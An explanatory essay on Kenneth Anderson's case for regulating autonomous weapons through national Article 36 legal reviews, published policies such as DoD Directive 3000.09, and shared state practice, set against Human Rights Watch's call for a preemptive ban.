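# Kenneth Anderson on governing autonomous weapons through national weapons reviews and shared state practice

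## The dispute over autonomous weapons and Anderson's case against starting with a treaty

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department adopted that definition in 2012, and many participants in the debate have used it since. Armed forces already rely on machines that come close to meeting it. The American Phalanx system on warships and Israel's Iron Dome fire at incoming missiles and rockets faster than a person could react, while an operator watches and can in principle call off the shot. The debate concerns machines that choose among possible targets, which leaves out landmines, since they go off without anyone pulling a trigger but only react to pressure.

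The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, and the rule on precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians. States, lawyers and campaigners have disagreed since 2012 about whether autonomous weapons also need their own treaty.

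Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University in Washington, has argued that the regulation of autonomous weapons should not start with a treaty. Human Rights Watch, which later became his main opponent, named him head of its arms division in 1991, according to Carnegie Council's *Kenneth Anderson*, though Crimes of War dates his directorship to 1992–1994. He joined American University in 1996. His usual co-author, Matthew Waxman of Columbia Law School, held senior posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Daniel Reisner, who joined them for one article, formerly headed the Israeli military's international law department.

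### November 2012 and the writings around it

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report that called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. *Losing Humanity* argued that such machines would lack the human qualities that restrain killing, and that nobody could properly answer for the deaths they caused. It also claimed that, on an initial evaluation, these weapons appeared unable to comply with the existing law of armed conflict at all. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which treats autonomy as a legitimate aim of weapons design and subjects it to special requirements.

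A coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the following April. Steve Goose, who by then directed the arms division that Anderson had once led, described it in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ethik und Militär, 2014). The campaign had about 50 member groups in some two dozen countries and modeled itself on the campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers.

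Anderson first stated his position before the ban campaign existed. He and Waxman wrote *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) for the general readers of the magazine *Policy Review*, and it dealt mostly with how the United States should set policy. They revised and extended the essay once the campaign began, as Anderson explained in a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The resulting Hoover Institution paper, published under the same title (Anderson and Waxman 2013), challenged the proposed ban directly. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman 2014), a law review article, worked out the legal detail. In 2016 Anderson wrote alone, comparing autonomous weapons with cyber-weapons. He and Waxman returned to the whole debate in a 2017 chapter for an Oxford handbook on law and technology.

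### The arguments against an early treaty

Much of the case against starting with a treaty rests on the claim that autonomy arrives gradually. Engineers automate one function at a time, so an army may never field a machine that is plainly its first autonomous weapon. Anderson and Waxman imagine a small robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. An early version recognises the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. A later version starts the attack itself unless the operator vetoes it. A still later one fires without the operator's approval, except when it estimates that civilian harm would exceed a set level. Treaty negotiators would have to decide which of these steps makes the robot a prohibited weapon.

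The treaties on chemical and biological weapons avoid this problem. Anderson and Waxman noted in 2012 that everyone agrees what the forbidden weapon is, so the task of those treaties is to regulate ingredients that also have lawful industrial uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would have to define the forbidden weapon itself.

Supporters of a treaty would decide which weapons to ban by the role humans play in using them. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) proposes a treaty that requires meaningful human control over the use of force and bans weapons that operate without it. Human Rights Watch adds that drafters can adapt existing international law and published principles on artificial intelligence. Negotiators would still have to agree how much control is enough. Pentagon officials face a similar problem, because they have to decide which borderline systems count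 as autonomous before they can apply the special requirements of their own directive. But they can revise the directive without consulting other countries.

Enforcing a treaty on autonomous weapons looks harder than defining them. Anderson and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a supervised weapon and an autonomous one have basically the same architecture, so whoever can build the first can probably reprogram it to run without supervision. Even if the code is unchanged, a veto means little when the operator has no time to use it or hasn't been trained in when to use it. An observer could hardly tell the two kinds of weapon apart without knowing how an army staffed and ran the system.

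Supporters of a treaty can point to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a partial answer. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, not lasers as a technology. A rule on autonomy could also be based on what a weapon is designed to do. It would probably depend more on good faith than the laser rule, because a software change can alter what a weapon does without changing anything an inspector could see from the outside.

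Anderson also argues that a ban would please governments with no prospect of having such weapons but do little to restrain those building them, some of which might sign and cheat, and that states outside the treaty would gain a clear technological advantage. He and Waxman made much the same argument against a milder proposal in 2013, when Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked states to pause work on these weapons until they had agreed on a framework. In their reply on Lawfare, *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they predicted that a moratorium would attract the states with the least invested and that the actors who worry everyone most would defect.

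Both sides can find support in the history of weapons bans. Diplomats tried and failed to outlaw submarines around the First World War. They then tried to require submarine crews to bring a ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but that rule proved impracticable in the Second World War. The ban on poison gas, by contrast, has been considerably effective despite some terrible breaches. The campaign's favourite precedent is the 1997 Ottawa Convention against antipersonnel landmines. Anderson and Waxman grant that many would call it quite successful, but they regard it as an exception. Human Rights Watch (2016) concluded instead that past disarmament treaties show a ban to be achievable and effective.

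By 2022 the organisation was proposing to move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons began, or outside the UN altogether (Common Dreams, 2022). No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and Anderson predicts a similar outcome for autonomous weapons. But his own reasoning suggests that such a treaty might still matter. He and Waxman expect even non-binding norms to make building unlawful weapons more damaging politically and diplomatically, and a treaty that most states had signed would presumably do at least as much.

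Anderson and Waxman shared the campaign's worry about acting too late. In 2012 they rejected "wait and see" as short-sighted because weapon designs become difficult to change over time. But they disagreed with the campaign about what to do early. In 2013 they argued that a treaty specifying technical conditions would soon go out of date, while one that avoided them would add little to the law of armed conflict.

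Human Rights Watch wanted the ban adopted before the technology entered military arsenals, and its best evidence is the laser protocol. States agreed to the protocol before armed forces had widely produced or fielded blinding lasers (IPS, *Rights Groups Call for Ban on Futuristic Killer Robots*, 2012), and Human Rights Watch (2015) offered the process as a model. Anderson and Waxman attributed its success in considerable part to military officers, who disliked the weapon. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, favoured new regulation of autonomous weapons but still thought the comparison failed on crucial points. The protocol shows that states can ban a weapon in advance, but it is weaker evidence that they can ban one that militaries want, and militaries badly want automation, above all for its speed.

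Anderson also argues that a ban could lead to avoidable deaths. A machine does not panic, take revenge or try to protect its own life, so in some settings it might identify targets more accurately than a frightened soldier, or use less force. A treaty that stopped development would prevent anyone from finding out. Human Rights Watch argues that compassion sometimes restrains soldiers, and that the law deters less when no individual faces punishment. Anderson and colleagues respond that much of the law of armed conflict exists to contain soldiers' fear and anger. On punishment, Anderson and Waxman argue that the law has always worked mainly by holding states and armed forces as a whole responsible.

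Neither side could point to results from working weapons. Human Rights Watch had predicted permanent limits on what machines could do, which its evidence could not support. Anderson and Waxman were describing a possibility, and they acknowledged this in their 2013 essay by qualifying the gains with "assuming there are any such gains". Their argument is strongest against a ban on development, which the campaign sought, because a ban on use alone would still allow research.

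### Why not cyber-weapons?

Anderson took a different approach in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* (2016), asking why diplomats were discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons but showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons. States had already used cyber-weapons, which were spreading fast. Small teams can make them, some can copy themselves and run out of control, and they threaten power grids, water systems and banks far from any battlefield. Advanced autonomous weapons were still hypothetical and, being physical machines, could do harm only where they were.

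Anderson offered several hypotheses for why states were more open to a treaty on autonomous weapons than on cyber-weapons. Many states can build cyber-weapons, so they think hard about what they would give up under a treaty. Only a handful could build advanced autonomous weapons, so the rest had an interest in restraining the leaders, especially the United States. Some Western European governments, secure under American protection, may have followed their domestic activists, who followed Human Rights Watch. Officials may also find it easier to propose sweeping principles for weapons that do not yet exist, because they do not have to confront the details. Anderson observed that states preferred to let practice develop in the cyber field. Meanwhile, independent experts had produced the *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how existing law applies to cyber-warfare. He thought states should be equally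 patient with autonomous weapons.

The comparison exposes an inconsistency, but a supporter of a treaty can also use it to argue for a pre-emptive ban. If states lose interest in banning a weapon once they have it, as Anderson's first hypothesis implies, then cyber-weapons are an example of what happens when negotiators wait.

### Meaningful human control

By 2014 much of the discussion among states and advocacy groups had turned to "meaningful human control", the idea that humans must keep a real say in each use of force. Anderson argues that this requirement is redundant if it means only that commanders must use weapons in ways that respect distinction, proportionality and the other existing rules. If it means that a human must take part in targeting regardless of the results, he argues, it contradicts those rules, because the test under them is a weapon's effects.

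Anderson and Waxman (2017) make the second charge most fully in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*. They argue that if a machine acting alone would kill fewer civilians in some setting than a machine under human control, a strict control requirement would forbid the less harmful option. They would have the law stay neutral between human and machine and choose only by which better limits harm. They also distrust the phrase as diplomacy, because the United States could say that its weapons already satisfy it, campaigners could read it as a ban, and other military powers could endorse it while building autonomous weapons in secret.

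Defenders of the requirement think other things matter besides effects. Human Rights Watch objects to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines, and Heyns wrote that robots should not hold the power of life and death over human beings. Anderson and Waxman concede that dignity is a genuine moral concern, but think it must yield at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people. The philosopher Peter Asaro offers a legal defence. He reads Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, and related treaties as tacitly assuming a human decision-maker, which would make human control part of the law already. Anderson, writing on Opinio Juris, called this reading thoughtful and creative but said it did not persuade him.

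The charge of inconsistency goes too far, because the law of armed conflict already imposes procedural duties. Parties to Additional Protocol I must review a new weapon regardless of the harm it later does, and attackers must take precautions before they know the outcome. A duty of human control could likewise safeguard the other rules. Anderson's hypothetical would still be a problem for such a duty, since a safeguard that leads to more civilian deaths is hard to defend, but whether it does so depends on how particular weapons perform.

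### Are such weapons still rare?

Anderson's advice to hold back rests partly on a forecast he and Waxman made in 2013, that genuine autonomy would remain rare for the foreseeable future. In 2016 he wrote that the new kind of weapon did not exist yet, and the 2017 chapter repeated the forecast, with an exception for cases of special need such as speed. Human Rights Watch agreed that the weapons did not yet exist but expected them sooner. In 2012 it cited experts who spoke of 20 to 30 years, and its 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* put the weapons "years, not decades, away".

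The drone war in Ukraine is the obvious test of this premise. Some drones there steer themselves onto a target after an operator has picked it, which lets the attack continue when jamming cuts the radio link. In 2012, Anderson and Waxman foresaw this pressure to automate. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is only semi-autonomous because a human chose the target, so its widespread use in 2025 and 2026 would not refute the premise. Drones that choose their own targets would refute it, but accounts of them are hard to assess because, as Anderson noted, outsiders can seldom tell how much the operator decided. The premise has been neither proved nor refuted, but it is a weaker basis for delay than it was in 2013.

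If autonomous weapons become common, Anderson's objections about drawing lines and about states that refuse to join will still apply. But states will then have the concrete cases he wanted them to learn from, so his claim that a treaty must be abstract because states lack experience will no longer hold.

In the meantime, Anderson proposes that each state review every new weapon under existing law, starting at the design stage, and publish the policies and principles it applies to autonomy. He also wants states to compare their practice, first with allies, until they develop common standards that a treaty might one day codify.

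## National weapons reviews: what they test and what they miss

The legal basis for these reviews is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. It requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) use a siege to explain "means" and "method". The autonomous weapons in a swarm are means of warfare, and using the swarm to attack every vehicle that enters or leaves a town is a method.

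Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine states conduct these reviews, based on their answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Belgium has a standing commission of six defence ministry officials who advise the chief of defence. In the Netherlands a working group investigates, a commission approves its opinion and the defence minister decides. The United States has no single review body, and lawyers in each part of the Defense Department review what that part buys.

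### The weapon itself

Reviewers first ask whether a weapon is unlawful however an army uses it. Anderson and colleagues describe three tests for this. A weapon fails the first if it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can aim it at a specific military target even in its intended uses. This rule is in Article 51(4)(b) of the Protocol (misprinted as Article 54(b)(4) in Anderson and Waxman's 2013 paper). A weapon does not fail just because it is inaccurate. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq broke the law by firing them towards cities, but the missiles were lawful because they could hit troops in open desert or very large bases.

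The second test, in Article 35(2), excludes weapons that by their nature cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The usual example is a shell filled with glass, because a surgeon could not find the fragments with an X-ray. The third test excludes weapons whose harmful effects nobody can control, such as a virus that spreads after it reaches its target.

Anderson argues that autonomy alone does not make a weapon fail any of these tests. An autonomous weapon with reliable enough information can strike a specific target. The suffering it causes depends on the munition, so a robot that fired glass-filled shells would be illegal because of the shells. The control test concerns a weapon's effects, and a machine does not fail it merely because its makers cannot predict every decision it makes.

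The first two answers are convincing. The third fits the wording of the rule but is less reassuring for a machine that searches for targets over a wide area for days, because the machine's effects depend largely on those unpredictable decisions.

The three tests exclude very little. Anderson and colleagues say that the bar for excluding a weapon is high and that very few weapons are indiscriminate by nature. Schmitt and Thurnher, who also oppose a ban, doubted that reviews would block autonomous weapons as a class.

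### The rules on use

A lawful weapon can still be used unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a prisoner with a rifle, and lawyers differ over how far a review should consider use. Schmitt and Thurnher would generally leave out proportionality and precautions in attack, because both depend on the circumstances of each attack. American reviewers likewise concentrate on the weapon. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, they ask whether its intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether it is inherently indiscriminate and whether it belongs to a prohibited class. If the weapon passes, they look for legal restrictions specific to it.

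This division works for a rifle because the soldier decides whom to shoot. With an autonomous weapon, programmers make some of those judgments in advance, so a reviewer who ignored how the weapon is used would miss much of what is new about it. Anderson and colleagues therefore expect reviewers to consider many specific facts, including how soldiers and the machine share the work.

The three rules on use raise different difficulties:

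- Distinction depends on the weapon's sensors and on its surroundings. In air combat over the open ocean there may be no civilians to confuse with combatants, while in a city the two mix.
- Proportionality has no accepted formula. Anderson and Waxman describe how a program might apply it, by estimating the civilian harm and the military advantage and comparing the difference with some standard of excess. Programmers would have to give numerical values to targets and to people. American officers already use software to estimate civilian harm, but it does not weigh that harm against the military advantage.
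- Precautions fall mostly to the commanders who plan an attack. Anderson and colleagues think they might prove the hardest requirement for a machine that is truly on its own, since it would have to notice a change in the situation and break off.

Anderson expects reviewers to approve many autonomous weapons for certain settings only, because a weapon may work in one setting and fail in another. They might allow a system to attack submarines but not to fight in city streets. Existing reviews often end in this kind of limited approval. The Dutch authorities told Boulanin and Verbruggen that they had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions, and the conditions bind the armed forces. German reviewers ask whether there is a broad enough range of realistic operations in which the army could use the weapon lawfully.

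### An invented example

The setting matters a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a system fires on 95% of the military contacts it meets and mistakenly fires on 2% of the civilian ones. The table shows the results for 100 contacts at sea and 100 in a city. The last row adds a restriction explained below.

| Setting | Military contacts | Civilian contacts | Military contacts hit | Civilian contacts hit | Civilian share of engagements |
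|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 98 | 2 | 93.1 | 0.04 | about 0.04% |
| City | 5 | 95 | 4.75 | 1.9 | about 29% |
| City, with a hard rule | 5 | 95 | 2.4 | 0.19 | about 7% |

The machine has the same 2% error rate in the first two rows, and a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that rate for both settings. But it hits a civilian contact about once in 2,300 engagements at sea and more than once in four in the city, because it meets far more civilians there.

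The law of armed conflict sets no error rate above which using a weapon becomes unlawful, though a commander who expected 29% of engagements to hit civilians would struggle to justify using the system. Anderson and Waxman accept that someone must set the confidence level a machine must reach before it fires. They expect that level to vary with the mission, as it does for human soldiers.

The machine's error rates would probably also be higher in the city than the example assumes. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, warns that systems trained on incomplete or biased data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. A reviewer could therefore learn little from good results at sea about how the machine would perform in the city.

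For early autonomous weapons, Anderson and Waxman suggest a fixed rule that avoids the hardest judgments. The weapon would hold fire, or ask an operator, whenever it identified a person within a set radius of the target. It would only have to detect people near the target, not tell civilians from combatants or weigh lives against military advantage.

If this rule stops nine in ten of the mistaken engagements in the city and half of the correct ones, the civilian share falls to about 7% (last row), but the system also hits half as many military targets. If the rule stopped the same share of both kinds, the system would hit fewer civilians, but they would still make up 29% of its engagements. The results also depend on the sensors, which may not detect a person behind a wall. Anderson and Waxman accept the loss of military usefulness because such weapons would do much less than the law allows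 and so would be clearly lawful.

### Lawyers at the design stage

Anderson wants reviews to start at the design stage, while a weapon is still easy to change. He and Waxman fear that once a government has spent heavily on a weapon, reviewers would look for reasons to justify it. Anderson and colleagues want lawyers to work with engineers from the beginning, and with soldiers who know where the weapon will operate and what its users can manage.

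For this to work, engineers need legal duties in a form they can test. Anderson and colleagues follow a Pentagon advisory board that wanted requirements to be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable". An instruction to distinguish civilians from combatants is too vague to test. But engineers can measure how often a system mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat in fog at a given distance, and whether it holds fire when its confidence drops below a set level.

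Someone still has to choose the level. Anderson and Waxman think engineers, lawyers, commanders and policymakers should debate it, and that the debate should be difficult. Writing the chosen level into software would also leave a record. In their 2012 essay, they predicted more legal challenges to proportionality decisions once machines helped make them, since a court might demand the code and the method behind it. That would improve accountability, at least where a court could obtain the code.

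Testing for rare mistakes takes many trials. Testers who see no mistake in about 150 independent trials can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake, and they have to repeat the trials for each new setting. SIPRI (2015) said the money and technical skill this testing demands give states a strong reason to share information. A Red Cross expert meeting in 2014 found it unclear how anyone could test these weapons adequately without standard methods.

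The law does not always require states to review a weapon early. Parties to the Protocol must review it from the study stage onwards, but Schmitt and Thurnher argue that other states need only do so before using it. General Pentagon policy does not specify when in the buying process the review should happen. Directive 3000.09 is stricter. Its 2012 version required lawyers to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

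### Whether the duty binds the United States

The United States is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds it only if the duty is also customary law. Anderson and his co-authors became more cautious about this over time. In 2012 he and Waxman acknowledged that the United States had not formally stated its position, but they thought it "almost certainly" regarded the article as custom. In 2013 they wrote "very likely". In 2014 they and Reisner noted that neither the United States nor Israel appeared to have an official view on the customary status of each aspect of Article 36. The three thought it prudent to say so because they included former officials of both governments.

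Schmitt and Thurnher took a middle position. They held that customary international law requires states to review new weapons before use, but found no consensus on a similar duty for new methods of warfare.

The American government has since rejected the stronger reading. Buchan quotes a 2021 UN document for its position that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law", and adds that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were the best way for a state to ensure that it used only lawful weapons, but did not call them a customary duty.

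The Red Cross also argues that states must review weapons as part of their general duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict. Buchan accepts this but considers the resulting duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It would apply just before a weapon enters service, and reviewers would not have to consider other branches of international law.

Anderson's proposal can work without a customary duty, since both countries reviewed weapons long before he wrote and have their own reasons to continue. But a government can change a policy more easily than a legal obligation. Anderson and Waxman also wanted the United States to insist that every state conduct Article 36 reviews, which is an awkward demand from a government that denies being bound to conduct them.

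### Systems that change after approval

A review assesses a weapon at one moment, and a system that keeps learning may later behave differently. Its developers may also be unable to explain why it acts as it does, even before it changes. Buchan argues that without such an explanation, good test results may reflect luck more than judgment. Enemies can also deceive these systems, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport.

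Anderson and colleagues did not think opaque software called for new law. They observed that people already operate complex equipment without understanding its inner workings, and that a general grasp of what it can and cannot do is enough to use it lawfully. This is a fair answer for operators, but it helps reviewers less, because they have to predict how a weapon will behave in situations nobody has tested.

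Buchan proposes that technical experts should have to persuade the reviewers. If the experts cannot, reviewers should impose strict conditions, such as defensive use only, stable surroundings or direct human control, and refuse approval if those conditions prove inadequate.

There is less agreement on when to repeat a review. Buchan thinks a new one is necessary only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but allowing defensive software to pursue attackers into their own networks would. Australia's defence department plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan says some scholars also favour continuous review, including Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, who wrote about the usefulness of weapons reviews in 2023. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) examines reviews of cyber-weapons, which also evolve, for guidance.

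Continuous review seems safer for a weapon that learns in service, since the weapon could change materially without anyone deciding to change it. Dutch reviewers can already require another review after a set period, and Belgium's commission reconsiders its advice when relevant new information appears. It would be simpler to stop the software from learning once it has passed its tests, and to treat each later update as a possible reason for a new review.

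### Few reviewers, judging their own weapons

The most obvious weakness of national reviews is that most states do not seem to conduct them. More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. In an undated announcement, SIPRI quoted its researcher Vincent Boulanin as saying that fewer than 20 states were known to have a formal review mechanism. Buchan gave the same figure in 2026 but took it from a 2019 article in the Australian publication *The Strategist*. The figure includes only known formal mechanisms, so it may miss secret or informal reviews, and it may have changed since 2019. But even if it were several times higher, most parties would still have no known procedure.

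This matters more as the weapons spread. SIPRI (2026) lists autonomous weapon systems among the arms now in routine use in armed conflicts. Anderson's best reply is that reviews matter most in the states that develop advanced weapons, and the United States, Britain, Germany and Israel all conduct them. But a state that buys a finished weapon also has to know whether it suits the places where its own army will fight, which the seller's review may not cover.

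Another objection is that defence ministries review weapons their own armed forces want. Belgium's commission only gives advice, though the chief of defence usually follows it. In Germany, a higher authority can overrule the reviewers. Reviews are usually secret, which Buchan says leads to doubts about how rigorous they are and whether some states conduct them at all.

To show that American reviewers do reject weapons, Anderson and Waxman wrote that Defense Department lawyers had turned down blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, several cyber-weapons more recently. Their evidence comes at least partly from their own interviews, the only source they cite at this point, so readers cannot check how many weapons the lawyers rejected or why. Good evidence would be hard to find even if reviewers were strict. In the Netherlands, officials warn a department early if its weapon is likely to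 fail review, so that it can withdraw the request or propose something else, and this kind of rejection may never appear in the record.

Anderson proposes that states publish their review procedures and share test results with allies. Allies who intend to fight alongside a weapon have good reason to examine the results closely, but may be reluctant to embarrass a partner. A treaty would not necessarily do better, because without inspectors each government would still judge its own compliance.

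States also have no common way of reviewing weapons. Belgium considers human rights law, while the United States usually does not. The Pentagon has no specific requirement to review new methods of warfare, although its lawyers advise on them where appropriate. This could be a serious gap for autonomous weapons, because Buchan classes a drone swarm attack as a method of warfare. With such differences between reviews, two careful states could reach different conclusions about the same system. Anderson and colleagues expect these differences to narrow as states compare their reviews, and they value discussion partly because it would reveal disagreements.

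Some of the most consequential software may escape review because it is not a weapon. Buchan discusses Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets, and Gospel, which marks buildings. Human analysts check the suggestions and officers make the final decision, so neither system is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A state that reviews only weapons and weapon systems, as the United States does, might not review such software.

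Buchan argues that Article 36 covers software that suggests targets as a means of warfare, because it directly affects an army's ability to attack, and cites Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders in support. Anderson has good reason to agree, because his point about operators who have no time to use their veto applies equally to an analyst who approves a long list of suggested targets. A reviewer would then have to test the software together with the people who use it, including how long they spend on each target and how often they reject one.

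## Published national policies and the call for American openness

A secret review can keep an unlawful weapon out of one army, but it does little to create common standards, because other governments cannot adopt or dispute one they have not seen. Anderson and Waxman wrote in 2017, "Shared norms require at least some shared information." They concluded that the United States and its allies would have to accept more openness than they might like.

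Anderson and Waxman also think openness serves American interests. In 2013 they warned that if Washington said little, expectations about these weapons would be shaped by others, some wanting a ban and some wanting hardly any limits. In their view, shared standards would also help win over the officers and lawyers who have to use or authorise the weapons.

### What they asked the United States to disclose

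Anderson and Waxman made most of their requests for openness in their 2013 paper. They wrote that the US government should declare its policies publicly, as it did with Directive 3000.09, and periodically state its legal reasons for developing or deploying weapons. It should be as open as it can about how it vets them, both during research and before deployment, including its standards and metrics. It should share test results with military allies, though not with the public. Anderson and Waxman also speculated that the same standards could later govern American arms exports and lead to a common export-control regime.

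Anderson and Waxman accept that much will stay secret. Officials fear that disclosure would reveal a weapon's capabilities or help a rival to copy it, so policy statements will be more general than critics want. They also see limits to how far a government can reassure sceptics about software it will not show them, so they strongly emphasise describing the vetting procedure.

A description of the procedure can also reveal a weapon's capabilities. Under the fixed rule they suggest for early systems, for example, a weapon holds fire when it detects a person near the target. An enemy who knew that the radius was 50 metres could protect a tank by keeping people within that distance. The Pentagon could safely publish how it tests the sensors, but it would have good reason to withhold the radius, which outsiders would most want to know.

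Anderson and Waxman want advocacy groups to press states to consider all the relevant legal, ethical, strategic and engineering factors, and to disclose how they conduct legal reviews. In effect, they are asking groups like Human Rights Watch to campaign for better reviews instead of a ban. Under their proposal, the International Committee of the Red Cross would encourage dialogue about proper standards, as it traditionally has.

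Anderson and Waxman argue that engineers are already making decisions that will carry over into autonomous weapons, and that norms form slowly, so a state that waits may lose its chance to shape them. This is their reply to officials who might object to any state committing itself while future technology and threats are so uncertain. Their argument is a good reason to start early but a weaker reason to accept commitments that are hard to undo. Policy declarations avoid that problem because a government can withdraw them, but other states then have less reason to rely on them.

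### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* in November 2012. Two years later, Anderson and colleagues called it the most extensive public statement by any state on how it intended to develop and deploy autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that no other country had published such a detailed policy before.

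Under the directive's central rule, designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to send the weapon, so a person need not approve each shot. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate. The vagueness lets one rule cover very different weapons but makes it hard for an outsider to say what would break the rule.

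The directive adds a senior review to the ordinary legal one. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. In the 2012 version, they were the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

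The testing rules require realistic trials and a search for unanticipated behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions. Operators must be trained in what the system can and cannot do.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) kept this structure. It added limits on the area in which a weapon may complete an attack and set up a working group on autonomous weapons. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer procedure might sound daunting but was meant to give project managers a green light, because they would now know which criteria to satisfy. Human Rights Watch welcomed the added design constraints and review requirements but criticised changes to definitions and terms, such as the removal of "human" from "human operator" in the definition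 of an autonomous weapon system, though the glossary defines an operator as a person.

Publishing a policy does not guarantee that people understand it. The directive bans no kind of weapon and only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, but an analysis on Lawfare described a widespread belief, even inside the Defense Department, that it bans certain kinds.

### How far the United States has met the requests

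The government has clearly met the request for public directives. It has done less to explain its legal reasons. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, sets out the general position that the law imposes duties on people, not weapons. But the department does not appear to have publicly explained why it approved any particular autonomous weapon.

The United States is unevenly open about how it vets weapons. Anderson and Waxman could already cite a public Air Force instruction from 2011 on legal reviews of weapons and cyber capabilities, and the directive identifies the officials who conduct the senior review. But neither version of the directive sets a numerical standard, such as a maximum error rate.

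No American review of an autonomous weapon, by lawyers or senior officials, appears to be public. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 revision. One senior expert said the process had started but indicated the details were classified. A month later, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reported that a new drone programme might force decisions on such weapons sooner.

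Some legal reviews of weapons can be published. In 1997 *The Army Lawyer*, an official journal, printed one of a combat shotgun. But little about a shotgun needs to be kept secret, and its review depended on what the ammunition does to the body, whereas a review of an autonomous weapon would have to discuss how well its software recognises targets.

Outsiders can see little of what the United States shares with its allies. In April 2023 American, British and Australian teams tested drones and ground vehicles together in England and exchanged target-recognition models during the trial. The trial did not test an autonomous weapon, but such trials give allies direct evidence of how each other's software performs, which is close to what Anderson and Waxman had in mind. Export policy has changed little. Both versions of the directive leave foreign sales to existing procedures, and the Harvard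 clinic argues that this does nothing to stop the weapons spreading.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Three months later he cut the Pentagon's operational testing office to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The directive gives that office a role in testing autonomous weapons. Neither step changed the rules on weapons reviews, but lawyers and testers who fear for their jobs may be less willing to delay a weapon, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that change.

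President Donald Trump then gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new version of the directive and required a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June. (The Defense Department also uses the name Department of War under a September 2025 order, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes.) Trump blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI and told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers while keeping rigorous oversight. Agencies must also bring their other relevant policies into line, which could include the rules on weapons reviews.

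The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. Meanwhile, the department has been reorganising for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

The memorandum could make American policy more open in one respect and less open in another. Trump gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to produce standard methods for testing national security AI and submit them for review "prior to publication, where appropriate". If the government publishes these methods, they could supply some of the standards and metrics that Anderson and Waxman wanted, though they would apply to AI in general. Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues. If the annex covers autonomous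 weapons, the public directive may no longer contain all the important rules.

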